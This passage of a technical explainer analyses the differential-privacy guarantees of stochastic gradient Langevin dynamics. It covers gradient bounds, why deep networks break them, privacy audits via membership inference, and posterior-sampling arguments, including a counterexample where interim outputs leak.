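| 3.33 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,000,000 | 0.043 | 0.19 |

The first row is a rough estimate because each record takes part in only about four updates. Reducing s below about 0.4 improves privacy very little. Going from 10,000 updates to a million takes 100 times the computation and lowers μ only from 0.22 to 0.19. Smaller steps do make the samples more accurate, so once s is small, the analyst can choose the step size by weighing accuracy against computing time, without losing privacy.

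How much Langevin time does a run need? That depends on how fast the chain mixes, meaning how fast it forgets its starting point and moves around the posterior. For a normal posterior with variance v, where each step multiplies the distance from the centre by 1 − h/(2v), that distance shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, for every 2v of Langevin time. With several parameters, the direction in which the posterior is widest sets the pace. If the run needs c such periods,

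μ ≈ G · √(2cv),

where v is now the variance in the widest direction. Privacy is cheap when the posterior is narrow compared with 1/G.

Suppose a logistic regression has 100 features, its feature vectors have length 1 and are spread evenly over all directions, and its true coefficients are close to zero. Each record then adds on average 1/400 to the precision (one over the variance) of each coefficient, because p(1 − p) is about 1/4 and each feature has an average square of 1/100. With 60,000 records and a nearly flat prior, the posterior variance of each coefficient is about 1/150.

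Five periods take a Langevin time of 0.067, or 20,000 updates at h = 3.33 × 10⁻⁶, and reduce the distance to 0.7% of its initial value. The formula with χ gives μ ≈ 0.31, which means ε ≈ 1.2 without added noise for a model of realistic size. The random choice of batches adds only about 3% to the noise variance by Welling and Teh's measure, so the sampling is also reasonably accurate.

More data makes it cheaper still. The posterior variance falls as 1/n, so for the same number of periods μ falls as 1/√n.

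The privacy loss rises when the analyst wants many independent samples. Drawing a hundred samples from the same posterior, three periods apart, takes a Langevin time of 4 and raises μ to 2. The loss also rises when the data contain little information about some combination of the coefficients. If the precision in one direction is 100 times lower, the chain needs to run 100 times as long and μ grows tenfold, from 0.31 to about 3, unless the prior narrows the posterior in that direction. The loss can be much larger for posteriors with several separate peaks, because the chain may take extremely long to cross from one to another.

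### Does SGLD allow more steps than DP-SGD?

Ge and colleagues derive a striking comparison from their theorem. They write both algorithms with a step size η along the average clipped gradient and a noise parameter γ. In SGLD the noise has standard deviation √η · √(2/γ), and in DP-SGD it has η · √(2/γ). For small noise ratios this gives

μ² ≈ 2G²γ · Σηₖ / n² for SGLD, and μ² ≈ 2G²γ · K / n² for DP-SGD.

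The total privacy loss therefore grows with the sum of the step sizes for SGLD and with the number of steps, K, for DP-SGD. If the size of step k falls as k^(−ν), with ν between 1/2 and 1, the sum grows much more slowly than K. For the batch size and clipping threshold considered, the permitted number of steps grows like n²/ln n for DP-SGD and like (n²/ln n)^(1/(1−ν)) for SGLD. With n = 60,000, ν = 0.6 and all constants ignored, this gives about 3 × 10⁸ steps for DP-SGD and 2 × 10²¹ for SGLD.

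The algebra is correct, but the comparison holds γ fixed, and at equal γ the two algorithms add different amounts of noise. The standard deviation of the noise scales with √η in SGLD and with η in DP-SGD, so SGLD adds more noise whenever η is below 1. At η = 0.001, the initial step size in the real-data experiments of Ge and colleagues, SGLD's noise has 32 times the standard deviation and 1,000 times the variance. Its squared privacy loss per step is smaller by the same factor of 1,000. For η above 1, DP-SGD would have the smaller loss.

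If DP-SGD adds the same noise as SGLD at every step, the two updates are identical and have the same privacy loss. The additional steps are also tiny, with η falling to around 10⁻¹³ of its initial scale by the end of the run with 2 × 10²¹ steps.

Under SGLD's noise rule, late, small steps add little to the privacy loss, but DP-SGD can follow the same schedule by raising its noise relative to the clipping threshold. Experiments are needed to show whether SGLD's rule gives a better model at the same μ. Ge and colleagues' experiments don't settle this, because they vary the noise of clipped SGLD and use training without added noise as the baseline.

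## Why deep networks break the gradient bound

Every total in the previous section contains the gradient bound G. Logistic and softmax regression have such a bound because their scores are linear in the parameters. A network with two or more layers multiplies its weights together, so the gradient for one weight contains other weights, which have no upper limit.

### Two weights are enough

The smallest example is a network that computes f = a·w·x from a single feature x and turns f into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), as logistic regression does. The gradient of the loss has two components,

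∂ℓ/∂w = (p − y) · a · x and ∂ℓ/∂a = (p − y) · w · x,

so its length is |p − y| · |x| · √(a² + w²). Even if x never exceeds 1, no finite G covers all values of a and w.

The factor p − y does not keep the gradients small for every pair of records. If the two candidate records have the same x and opposite labels, their multipliers are p − 1 and p. These differ by 1 whatever the network predicts, so the two gradients differ by |x| · √(a² + w²). With x = 1 and the settings of the worked case (60,000 records, batches of 256, h = 3.33 × 10⁻⁶), the two possible results of an update are 0.214 · √(a² + w²) noise standard deviations apart.

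| a | w | Distance between the two gradients | Distance between the two results, in noise standard deviations | Both error rates of an attacker who knows the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.30 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 2.1 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 21 | practically 0 |

All three rows describe the same classifier, because the predictions depend only on the product a·w. The likelihood is therefore constant along the curve a·w = 1, so no amount of data can rule out the bottom row, and only the prior makes it less probable than the others.

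### Growth with depth

Most networks alternate matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Multiplying the input of ReLU by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. In a network with D layers and no added constants (biases), multiplying every weight by c therefore multiplies the output by c^D:

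f(cθ; x) = c^D · f(θ; x).

Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives c · ∇f(cθ; x) = c^D · ∇f(θ; x), so the gradient of the output grows by a factor of c^(D−1). With ten layers and weights that are 50% larger, that factor is 1.5⁹, or about 38. The permitted step size is inversely proportional to the square of G, so it would have to be almost 1,500 times smaller.

This growth is easy to overlook during training because the typical gradient can shrink while the largest one grows. The same scaling makes the outputs 58 times larger and the predictions far more confident. The multiplier in the loss gradient then drops towards zero for correctly classified records, and their gradients usually shrink with it. For a misclassified record, the multiplier approaches its maximum and the gradient grows by the full factor of 38 or more.

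With biases, the exact scaling rule no longer holds, but the problem remains. *DP-SGD Without Clipping*, by Béthune, Masséna and colleagues, considers networks in which each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most K. For K above 1, their upper bound on the loss gradient grows like K^D with depth D, and they call it "vacuous" for deep networks.

With normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network to a standard size, the gradient grows as the weights shrink instead. If multiplying a layer's weights by c leaves the output unchanged, the same differentiation shows that the gradient is divided by c. The gradient therefore grows without bound as the weights approach zero, unless a safety constant in the rescaling prevents it. Batch normalisation also computes the rescaling from the whole batch, so one record changes the gradients of the others,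 and the noise ratio s does not account for that.

### How large gradients are in practice

Private training with clipping requires computing the norm of each record's gradient, and *StraightDP* (2026) logs these norms for a rectified-flow transformer, a kind of generative model. In one setting, the median was 1,337 and the 90th percentile was 2,156. Using G = 2,156 in the worked case would give s ≈ 920, and a tenth of the gradients had even larger norms. These norms depend on the network and on how the loss is scaled, so they don't carry over to other models, but they show how far above 1 a gradient norm can be.

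Engineers usually monitor the norm of the batch gradient, which can be much smaller than the norms of the per-record gradients because these point in different directions and partly cancel in the average. *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (2026) reports two runs with AlexNet, an image classifier. The first run clipped each record's gradient to a norm of 45, and about 11 gradients per batch still exceeded that threshold after the early epochs. The second clipped only the batch gradient, to a norm of 15, and clipping took effect about once per epoch. A training log can therefore look normal even when many per-record gradients are large.

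The gradient bound can also depend on the amount of noise. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) tracks the distribution of gradient norms while a small vision transformer learns to classify scenes. As ε decreases, which means more noise relative to the clipping threshold, the whole distribution shifts towards larger norms. A bound estimated from a run with little noise may therefore be too low for a noisier run.

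### Can a bound for the actual run replace G?

Even if G only has to cover the parameters visited in one run, the largest per-record gradient in the training log is not a valid choice, because the log contains only records from the dataset. Differential privacy also concerns any record that might replace one of them. Suppose the two-weight network gives every training record's label a probability of 0.99. All multipliers in the log are then 0.01 in size. A replacement record with the same feature as a training record but the opposite label has a multiplier of 0.99, so its gradient is 99 times as long. The logged maximum also depends on the data, so publishing a privacy guarantee computed from it can reveal something about the records.

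*DP-aware AdaLN-Zero* (2026), which deals with heavy-tailed gradients in diffusion models, derives a worst-case bound for each record's gradient. It separately logs high percentiles, such as the 95th and 99th, only as a diagnostic.

Measured gradients can support a narrower guarantee. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, study how to delete a given record from a trained model so that the result is hard to tell from a model that never used it. Because they need a guarantee only for that record in that dataset, they can fit the noise to the record's influence. In their experiment, this required a median of 11 times less noise than protecting every training record equally. But the guarantee does not cover a dataset with different contents or an attacker who tests for a different record.

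Even this narrower approach does not yet extend to SGLD on deep networks. If training is deterministic, the analyst can compute the record's gradients along the path. Noise makes the path random, so the analyst needs a bound that holds on nearly all possible paths. Benarroch and colleagues have such a bound only for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large parameters. They say the main obstacle for deep models is controlling these gradients when training is nonlinear.

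### Weight decay and Gaussian priors

Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step, and a normal prior has the same effect in SGLD. Both make large weights less likely, but neither sets a hard limit, because the next draw of Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large. Béthune and colleagues similarly say that methods that control a network's Lipschitz constant through regularisation "fail to produce formal guarantees".

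The prior also gives a poor idea of where the run will go. With a standard normal prior on both weights of the two-weight network, the chance that √(a² + w²) exceeds r is e^(−r²/2), so values above 4.7 occur about once in 60,000 draws. But if all 60,000 records have x = 1 and y = 1, the data pull the weights away from zero, and the posterior has a peak at a = w ≈ 3.3. There √(a² + w²) is about 4.7, which is a typical value for this dataset.

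### A bound that holds with high probability

Benarroch and colleagues count the small probability of very large gradients towards δ for ridge regression, which also has no gradient bound. Their proof shows what a network would need for the same approach to work.

In ridge regression, the gradients can be bounded by first bounding the parameters, provided that feature vectors and outcomes have limited length. With full batches and Gaussian noise, the parameters at every step follow an exact normal distribution. If training starts from zero and outcomes have size at most 1, the mean never exceeds √n/(2√λ) in length on any permitted dataset, where λ is the strength of the penalty. Adding an allowance for the noise gives a limit that the parameters stay within throughout the run with probability at least 1 − ρ, and this limits the gradients.

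The second step turns the probability into a privacy guarantee. It is not valid simply to assume that no large gradient occurs, because under that condition the noise is no longer Gaussian. Instead, they imagine a second algorithm that uses the same noise but clips gradients at the limit. The standard analysis covers this imaginary algorithm, and its output equals that of the real one except with probability ρ. Switching from the real algorithm to the imaginary one and back costs

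(1 + e^ε) · ρ

in δ. The factor e^ε means that a weak guarantee requires a much smaller ρ, but this is cheap here, since the gradient limit depends on ρ only through the square root of a logarithm.

With 38,400 records, 1,537 parameters, 800 steps and λ = 0.1n, the gradient limit is 2.66 for ρ = 10⁻⁸. Composition over the 800 steps then gives μ ≈ 2.6, or ε ≈ 14 at δ = 0.00001, where neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one record. Publishing only the final parameters allows a much stronger guarantee. However, the privacy comes mostly from the penalty, which grows with the dataset. With a fixed penalty of λ = 1, the same formulas give a gradient limit of about 100 and μ ≈ 100 for the whole run.

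A deep network lacks both properties the proof relies on. Its parameters do not follow a normal distribution with a known mean and variance, and no formula limits how far an unfavourable dataset can shift them. Many successful training runs on one dataset cannot make up for these missing properties, because δ must cover the worst permitted dataset.

### A finite bound can be useless

Suppose the analyst does force every weight matrix in a ten-layer ReLU network without biases to stretch vectors by a factor of at most 2, and limits inputs to length 1. The gradient for one layer then has length at most √2 · 2⁹, or about 724. The √2 comes from the softmax loss and the 2⁹ from the other nine layers. The bound G for all ten layers together is √10 times as large, about 2,290.

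The bound is correct, but the settings of the worked case would give an s of about 980. Matching the privacy at G = 1 with the same number of updates would require steps 5 million times smaller, and the chain would hardly leave its starting point.

The largest gradient that can occur may be much smaller than this bound. But Béthune and colleagues note that finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no efficient method works for all networks unless P = NP. Practical methods therefore tend to bound the constant by multiplying the limits of the layers, as here.

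### Is a gradient bound necessary at all?

*Differential Privacy of Noisy (S)GD under Heavy-Tailed Perturbations* (Şimşekli, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues, 2024) proves a privacy guarantee without clipping or a gradient bound. The theorem covers Gaussian and heavier-tailed noise, and it applies to releasing the parameters from one step. The difference between two records' gradients may grow in proportion to the size of θ, but the loss must pull θ back strongly whenever θ is large, so that the run rarely visits places where the difference is large. The guarantee is (0, δ)-differential privacy with δ of order log(n)/n, however long the run.

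The theorem also requires a smooth loss, meaning one whose gradient changes at a bounded rate. The two-weight network's loss is not smooth. At w = 0 the network predicts p = 1/2, and the gradient with respect to w changes at a rate of a²x²/4 as w moves, which grows without bound as a increases. Weight decay can supply the pull towards the centre, but it does not make the loss smooth. Şimşekli and colleagues mention some one-hidden-layer networks as examples for the condition on the pull and for an optional further assumption, but not for the smoothness condition.

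The guarantee is also weak. Béthune and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that δ should be below 1/n, which a δ of order log(n)/n exceeds once n is large enough. In the experiments, which use linear and logistic regression with ten features, δ is 0.1 and 0.25. An algorithm that published each person's record with probability 0.1 would also satisfy (0, 0.1)-differential privacy, while exposing about 3,000 people out of 30,000. According to *Rényi Differential Privacy for Heavy-Tailed SDEs via Fractional Poincaré Inequalities* (2025), δ also grows with the number of parameters d, like d^1.5/n for Gaussian noise. With a million parameters and all constants ignored, δ is at least 1, which guarantees no privacy, unless there are more than a billion records.

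Ge and colleagues, who published a theory of SGLD for deep networks in November 2026, enforce the gradient bound for privacy by clipping each record's gradient. Their analysis of how well the trained network predicts makes no assumption about the tails of the raw gradients.

### How an audit bounds ε from below

An audit can show that SGLD leaks data, which the lack of a privacy proof does not establish. The auditor trains many models, some on a dataset D and some on a neighbouring dataset D′, and an attacker guesses which dataset each model was trained on. A false positive is a guess of D′ for a model trained on D, and a false negative is the reverse.

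Differential privacy limits an attacker's rate of correct detections to e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. With FP and FN for the two error rates, the attacker correctly detects D′ at a rate of 1 − FN, so an (ε, δ)-private algorithm must satisfy

1 − FN ≤ e^ε · FP + δ, and therefore ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FN)/FP).

Swapping D and D′ gives a second bound with FN and FP exchanged, and the auditor uses the larger of the two. If an attacker has a 5% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate, and δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln(0.80/0.05), or about 2.8.

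The auditor only has estimates of the error rates. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), which states the bound as the logarithm of the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate, adds that these estimates must be statistically valid. Auditors therefore use upper confidence limits for the error rates, so the number of trials caps the ε that an audit can demonstrate. If the attacker makes no mistakes in 1,000 trials of each kind, the upper limit on each error rate is 0.37%, and the audit can report an ε of at most ln(0.9963/0.0037) ≈ 5.6, even if the true ε is 50 or infinite.

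Audits give a lower bound on ε, and accounting gives an upper bound. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) explains that the analysis is tight if the two bounds agree, and that otherwise the accounting, the attack or both could be improved. For an unclipped network, accounting gives no finite upper bound to compare with the audit result.

A failed attack does not prove that a model is private, since a better attack might succeed. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) studies audits that use a single training run and guess whether each of many records was in the training data. It argues that simple guessing strategies may underestimate ε, and tests whether stronger attacks raise the estimate. The audit in *StraightDP* planted 50 unusual records in the training data, and the trained model did not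 favour any of them. This is reassuring, but the paper's formal guarantee comes from clipping and accounting, and would hold without the audit.

### Heller and Fetaya's audit of unclipped SGLD

Heller and Fetaya audited SGLD on ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, using two standard sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). Differential privacy must protect every permitted record, so they could choose one that would be easy to detect.

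They built the neighbouring dataset D′ by replacing one record of the original dataset D with the average of four randomly chosen training images that have different labels. This averaged image lies outside the normal range of photographs but still resembles the data enough for a network to learn it quickly. To label it, they trained a set of models on D and picked, from the labels of the four source images, the one to which these models gave the lowest average score. Models trained without the new record will therefore tend to misclassify it, while models trained on it may soon classify it correctly.

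A second set of models, each trained on D or D′ with equal probability, was used to fit the attack. The attack uses only the probability that a model gives to the chosen label for the blended image, which it compares with a threshold. Its error rates were measured on a third, independent set of models. A separate threshold was fitted for each epoch (one pass through the data) so that the leakage could be tracked during training.

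They evaluated the attack on 1,000 models for each learning rate and put the highest ε they could demonstrate at 5.60, with δ = 0.00001 and 90% confidence. That figure matches 1,000 error-free trials for each of the two error rates. If the 1,000 models were instead split between D and D′, each rate would rest on about 500 trials and the ceiling would be about 4.9. The difference hardly matters for the conclusion. (The paper also prints the inequality between the error rates and ε the wrong way round, but the lower bound it uses is correct.)

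On CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.001, the demonstrated ε quickly became high while accuracy was still in the mid-70s. The same network can reach more than 90%, so stopping early enough to avoid this leakage would lower accuracy considerably. On CIFAR-100 with the same learning rate, the privacy loss became large even earlier in training.

The previous section's accounting covers an attacker who can read every parameter vector of the run, but the attacker in this audit uses only a single predicted probability from one model. Publishing the whole chain can't be more private than publishing that probability.

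The cause of the leakage is less clear. The record was chosen so that models not trained on it would get it wrong, which makes a large gradient likely, but the step size may also have been too large. The reported learning rates are effective values, equal to hn/(2b) in the notation used here. With 50,000 training images and batches of 32, they correspond to the following settings.

| Learning rate | Step size h | s if G were 1 |
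|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 |
| 0.000076 | 9.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.49 |

At the larger learning rate, which produced the high values described above, one record could shift an update by 1.8 noise standard deviations even if no gradient were longer than 1. This is partly because the batches are small, so each record in a batch is weighted as if it appeared more than 1,500 times. Repeated passes through the data add to the privacy loss. If the network used batch normalisation, as ResNet18 usually does, the record could also change the gradients of other images in its batch. The audit shows that unclipped SGLD leaked information in these runs, but not that gradient size alone was responsible. Separating the causes would require repeating the audit with the same steps and noise, but with clipped gradients and without batch normalisation.

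### Less leakage on average

*Characterizing Membership Privacy in Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) seems to suggest the opposite, since it found that SGLD without clipping leaks less than ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The study measured leakage with a membership inference attack, which guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on that record is below a threshold.

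They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random test record. Blind guessing gives 0.5. They trained a small fully connected network on 400 of 1,000 German credit applications and a ResNet-18 on images of breast tissue.

| Data | Training method | AUC of the attack | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | SGD | 0.677 | 1.000 | 0.734 |
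| Credit | SGLD | 0.536 | 0.811 | 0.736 |
| Credit | SGD with dropout | 0.527 | 0.859 | 0.747 |
| Tissue | SGD | 0.669 | 0.993 | 0.823 |
| Tissue | SGLD | 0.641 | 0.973 | 0.817 |
| Tissue | SGD with dropout | 0.662 | 0.994 | 0.818 |

SGLD reduced the attack's success on both datasets, though only slightly on the tissue images, with almost no loss of test accuracy. Much of the effect probably comes from less overfitting. On the credit data, the gap between training and test accuracy fell from 27 to 7.5 percentage points, which leaves a smaller difference for a loss-based attack to exploit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and is unrelated to Langevin sampling, protected the credit data slightly better than SGLD did.

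These results don't conflict with the audit by Heller and Fetaya, because an AUC averages over records while ε depends on the worst one. An attack would also have an AUC of 0.536 if it identified 7.2% of the training records with certainty and did no better than chance on the rest. On the credit data, that would be 29 of the 400 applicants. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened, but the AUC doesn't rule it out. Wu and colleagues study membership privacy as a relaxation of differential privacy, which they consider too strict for most applications.

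They also prove a bound on the expected leakage, defined as how far the best attack can raise the probability that a record was in the training data above its prior value. The theorem assumes that no record's loss ever exceeds a constant B. Apart from an error term for imperfect sampling, the bound is

(B/4) · (e^(2B) − 1).

The leakage is a difference between two probabilities, so it can never exceed 1. The bound exceeds 1 once B is above about 0.86, which makes it uninformative. In a two-class problem where either label may occur with any input, keeping B below that level would force every predicted probability to lie between 42% and 58%. Even a model that always predicts 50% regardless of the data, and therefore cannot leak anything, has B = 0.69 and a bound of 0.52.

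## Relying on convergence to the posterior instead

Step-by-step accounting doesn't work when a network has no gradient bound. In 2015, Wang and colleagues gave a second argument, based only on the run's final parameters. If these are a random draw from the posterior, the randomness of that draw can hide a single record. This argument requires a bound on the likelihood instead of the gradient, and it requires the run to have converged.

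### One draw from the exact posterior

Suppose log p(x | θ) lies between −B and B for every permitted record x and every θ. Then one exact sample from the posterior is 4B-differentially private, with δ = 0 and any prior. To see why, replace record x in dataset D by x′ to get D′, and compare the two posterior densities at the same θ:

p(θ | D′) / p(θ | D) = [ p(x′ | θ) / p(x | θ) ] · [ Z(D) / Z(D′) ].

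Z(D), the constant that makes the density integrate to 1, is the integral over all θ of the prior times the likelihoods. The first factor is at most e^(2B) because the two log-likelihoods differ by at most 2B. The second factor has the same bound. At each θ, the integrands of Z(D) and Z(D′) differ only in the likelihood of one record, so their ratio is at most e^(2B), and so is the ratio of the integrals. The product of the two factors is therefore at most e^(4B).

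The constant is smaller for a classifier. The log-probability of a label is never positive, so two log-probabilities differ by at most B, and the same proof gives 2B. If the model never gives any label a probability below 1%, B is ln 100, or about 4.6. One sample then has an ε of 9.2, or 18.4 by the general formula. Neither is strong protection, and more data doesn't improve it because the bound doesn't depend on n. The guarantee also covers only one sample. The ε values of independent samples add, so a hundred samples have a total ε a hundred times as large, which is a problem for a Bayesian analyst who wants to average over many.

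The result is a special case of the exponential mechanism, a general method that McSherry and Talwar published in 2007. It draws θ with probability proportional to e^(−w·L(θ; D)), times a fixed base distribution, and its ε is 2w times the sensitivity of L. Here L is the total loss, its sensitivity is at most 2B, the base distribution is the prior, and w = 1 gives 4B. Choosing a smaller weight w gives any ε the analyst wants:

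w = ε / (4B), for ε up to 4B.

In SGLD this means multiplying the loss gradients by w and leaving the noise alone. (Wang and colleagues also raise the prior to the power w. Privacy does not require that, since the prior contains no data.)

The weight has a statistical price. With many records and a well-behaved model, the posterior is roughly normal and centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, and that estimate varies around the truth with about the same variance as the posterior. A single draw therefore has twice the variance of the estimate. Weighting the likelihood by w leaves the centre where it was but multiplies the posterior variance by 1/w, so the total variance is larger than that of the estimate by a factor of

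1 + 1/w = 1 + 4B/ε.

With B = 4.6 and ε = 1, the factor 1 + 4B/ε is about 19, so the analyst needs about 19 times as many records to get the same precision. For a classifier, the sharper constant reduces this to about 10. *Differentially Private Statistical Inference through β-Divergence One Posterior Sampling* (2023) describes an alternative for models in which a few summary statistics determine the posterior. The analyst adds noise to those statistics once and can then release the whole posterior. That noise does not grow with n, so its relative effect disappears as data accumulate, whereas the factor stays the same.

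Others had shown that posterior sampling can protect privacy before Wang and colleagues did. *Bayesian Differential Privacy through Posterior Sampling* (Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2013) showed that unmodified Bayesian inference can give private access to data under certain conditions on the prior. Darakhshan Mir independently reached a similar result in a 2013 thesis, using a bound on the log-likelihood that has to hold only with high probability. Wang and colleagues credit both and present their analyses of statistical efficiency and approximate samples as new.

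### Gradient and curvature conditions in place of B

Logistic regression with unbounded parameters has no finite B. Minami, Arai and colleagues showed in *Differential privacy without sensitivity* that a posterior sample can still be (ε, δ)-differentially private. They require the loss to be convex in θ with gradients no longer than G, and the prior to be at least as sharply curved as a normal distribution with precision λ (variance 1/λ). The guarantee then holds for any weight w up to 1 that satisfies

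w ≤ (ε/(2G)) · √( λ / (1 + 2 ln(1/δ)) ).

A normal posterior with variance v shows where this comes from. Replacing a record changes the gradient of the weighted loss by at most 2wG, which moves the posterior's centre by at most 2wGv, or 2wG√v standard deviations. The prior guarantees that v is at most 1/λ, so the shift is at most 2wG/√λ standard deviations. The proof extends this to non-normal posteriors by showing that the logarithm of the density ratio is rarely far from its mean. *Rényi Differential Privacy Mechanisms for Posterior Sampling* (Geumlek, Song and Chaudhuri, 2017) derives a Rényi bound under the same conditions, equal to that of a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 2wG/√λ.

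With G = 1, a standard normal prior, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the largest permitted weight is about 0.10. Using the ordinary posterior (w = 1) would require a prior standard deviation of about 0.10. Minami and colleagues apply the result to logistic regression with feature vectors of length up to r. They set G = r, but their model has an intercept, which raises the bound to √(r² + 1).

This formula uses only the curvature of the prior, but the data usually make the posterior much narrower. *Differentially Private Sampling from Rashomon Sets, and the Universality of Langevin Diffusion* (2022) proves a bound that also uses the curvature of the loss. If every record's loss has curvature of at least m and a gradient of at most G within a bounded region, the ordinary posterior is private for ε below 1 once n exceeds a constant times G² · ln(1/δ)/(ε²m). The theorem does not specify the constant,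 so it shows how privacy improves with n but cannot be used to certify a particular run.

Releasing one exact sample instead of the whole run roughly halves μ in the earlier logistic regression, where the chain mixes quickly. With 60,000 records, G = 1 and a posterior variance of about 1/150, the normal approximation gives μ ≈ 2 · √(1/150) ≈ 0.16 for one exact sample, while step-by-step accounting gave 0.31 for publishing all 20,000 parameter vectors. The reduction would be much larger for a slow chain, but convergence is also hardest to guarantee when the chain is slow. None of these results applies to neural networks, because they all require a gradient bound and a convex loss.

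### What an approximate sample inherits

SGLD draws approximate samples, so the guarantee has to survive some error. The relevant measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that, for every permitted dataset, the sampler's output is within δ′ of a posterior whose exact samples are ε-differentially private. As in the proof for ridge regression, switching from the real algorithm to the ideal one costs δ′, and switching back costs e^ε · δ′. The sampler is therefore

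(ε, (1 + e^ε) · δ′)-differentially private.

For ε = 1 and a total δ of 10⁻⁵, δ′ must be at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. For the classifier with ε = 9.2, it must be at most 10⁻⁹. No convergence diagnostic can confirm distances this small, since an event with a probability of 10⁻⁶ would typically not occur in 100,000 independent runs. The condition must also hold for datasets the analyst does not have, so only a proof can establish it.

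A fixed step size makes the condition even harder to meet, because the chain then settles on a distribution slightly different from the posterior. For a normal posterior with variance v, a step size of h = v/10 makes the chain's variance 2.6% too large, which gives a δ′ of about 0.006. Reducing δ′ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ requires a step size of about v/22,000. This argument counts the whole difference as a possible leak, even though a slightly wider distribution may be just as private as the posterior.

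Minami and colleagues give a sufficient number of steps for full-batch Langevin sampling when the loss is convex and smooth. For a logistic regression with 60,000 records, 100 features, G = 1, a standard normal prior and the weight of 0.10 from above, their formula gives about 5 × 10²⁴ steps. *Resolving the Mixing Time of the Langevin Algorithm to its Stationary Distribution* (2022) shows that, with a suitable step size, the chain approaches its own limiting distribution in about κ steps times a logarithm, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. Here κ is about 1,500, so some tens of thousands of steps suffice for this. However, the limiting distribution still differs from the posterior because the step size is finite.

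Some convergence theorems use Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Heller and Fetaya point out that this is the wrong measure for privacy. For example, a sampler could round an exact draw to nine decimals and make the last digit even for D and odd for D′. Its output would stay within about 10⁻⁹ of an exact sample, but the last digit would reveal which dataset was used. The Gaussian noise in SGLD's last update would blur such a pattern, but a Wasserstein bound alone does not determine by how much.

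In their 2015 experiments, Wang and colleagues drew the single posterior sample with a method related to SGLD, which they ran "long enough so that we are confident" that the sample was valid. Their approach beat objective perturbation, an established private technique, on both datasets. The ε in that comparison holds only if the sample was valid.

### A private beginning, a private end and a leak in between

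The first few updates of SGLD reveal little if each is private, and so does a sample from a private posterior, but Heller and Fetaya proved that the outputs in between may not be private. For any δ below 0.5, any ε, however small, and any ε′, however large, they construct a problem in which one posterior sample is (ε, δ)-differentially private but the output of SGLD after some number of steps is not (ε′, δ)-differentially private.

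The construction uses the linear regression and two datasets from the check of a single update, where the second dataset replaces one record (z, cz) with (z/2, cz/2). The regression noise has precision β, and the prior is normal with mean 0 and precision λ. Both runs move toward nearly the same slope, c, but the second gets there slightly more slowly because halving the record's feature value cuts its gradient at any given slope to a quarter.

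At the end, the lag almost vanishes. The prior pulls each posterior towards zero, so its centre lies just short of c. The two centres differ by about (3/4) · cλ/(n²βz²), and the posterior standard deviation is about 1/(z√(nβ)). The squared ratio of this difference to the standard deviation, which governs the privacy loss, is therefore of order c²/n³.

In the interim phase, the lag is a small fraction of the remaining distance to c, of order 1/n for each pass through the data, but it can still be large if c is huge. The spread from the random starting point shrinks as fast as the distance does, so the lag grows relative to the spread until the sampling noise dominates. At its peak, the squared ratio of lag to spread is at least of order c²/n². If c grows like n^(3/2) · √ε, the posterior loss stays at about ε while the interim loss grows at least like nε.

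In their numerical example, n = 14,123,159, c = 14,357,597, β = 1, λ = 0.1 and z = 1.8, and one posterior sample is (1, 0.001)-differentially private. The run starts at a draw from the prior and uses batches of one record in a fixed shuffled order. Because all the distributions are normal or very nearly normal, the gap can be calculated directly.

| Passes through the data | Distance from c | Lag of the second run | Standard deviation | Lag in standard deviations | Both error rates of an attacker |
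|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 million | 0.17 | 2.3 | 0.07 | 49% |
| 10 | 656,000 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 35% |
| 29 | 1,860 | 0.00089 | 0.00044 | 2.0 | 16% |
| 40 | 62 | 0.000041 | 0.00015 | 0.28 | 45% |
| Exact posterior | 0.03 | 0.0000000017 | 0.00015 | 0.00001 | 50% |

The attacker in this table sees only the parameter value after the given number of passes. After 29 passes, that value has an ε of about 7.7 at δ = 0.001, compared with at most 1 for the posterior. This loss of privacy is clear but not dramatic. Heller and Fetaya's general inequality is too loose to show it, because its lower bound on ε is negative with these numbers. The theorem needs larger values of c, and multiplying c by ten would multiply every lag in the table by ten.

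### Why the gradient-bound theorem survives

The step-by-step theorem limits the privacy loss at every stage of a run, including the interim phase. The two results are still compatible because squared loss has no gradient bound. In the example, the length of a record's gradient is about 46.5 million at the start and about 0.1 near the posterior.

An analyst could restrict θ to the region the run crosses and set G to 46.5 million. The theorem would hold, but with μ = 1 the whole run could last only 1/G², or about 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁶, in Langevin time. The first 29 passes take 3.9 × 10⁻⁷, nearly a billion times as long. For any fixed G, c can be chosen so that the early gradients exceed G. The counterexample is therefore not evidence against SGLD on logistic regression, where one G covers every parameter value. Heller and Fetaya conclude that SGLD is unsuitable for private learning unless the analyst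 can guarantee approximate convergence or limits the number of steps. Limiting the steps helps only if the gradients are also bounded.

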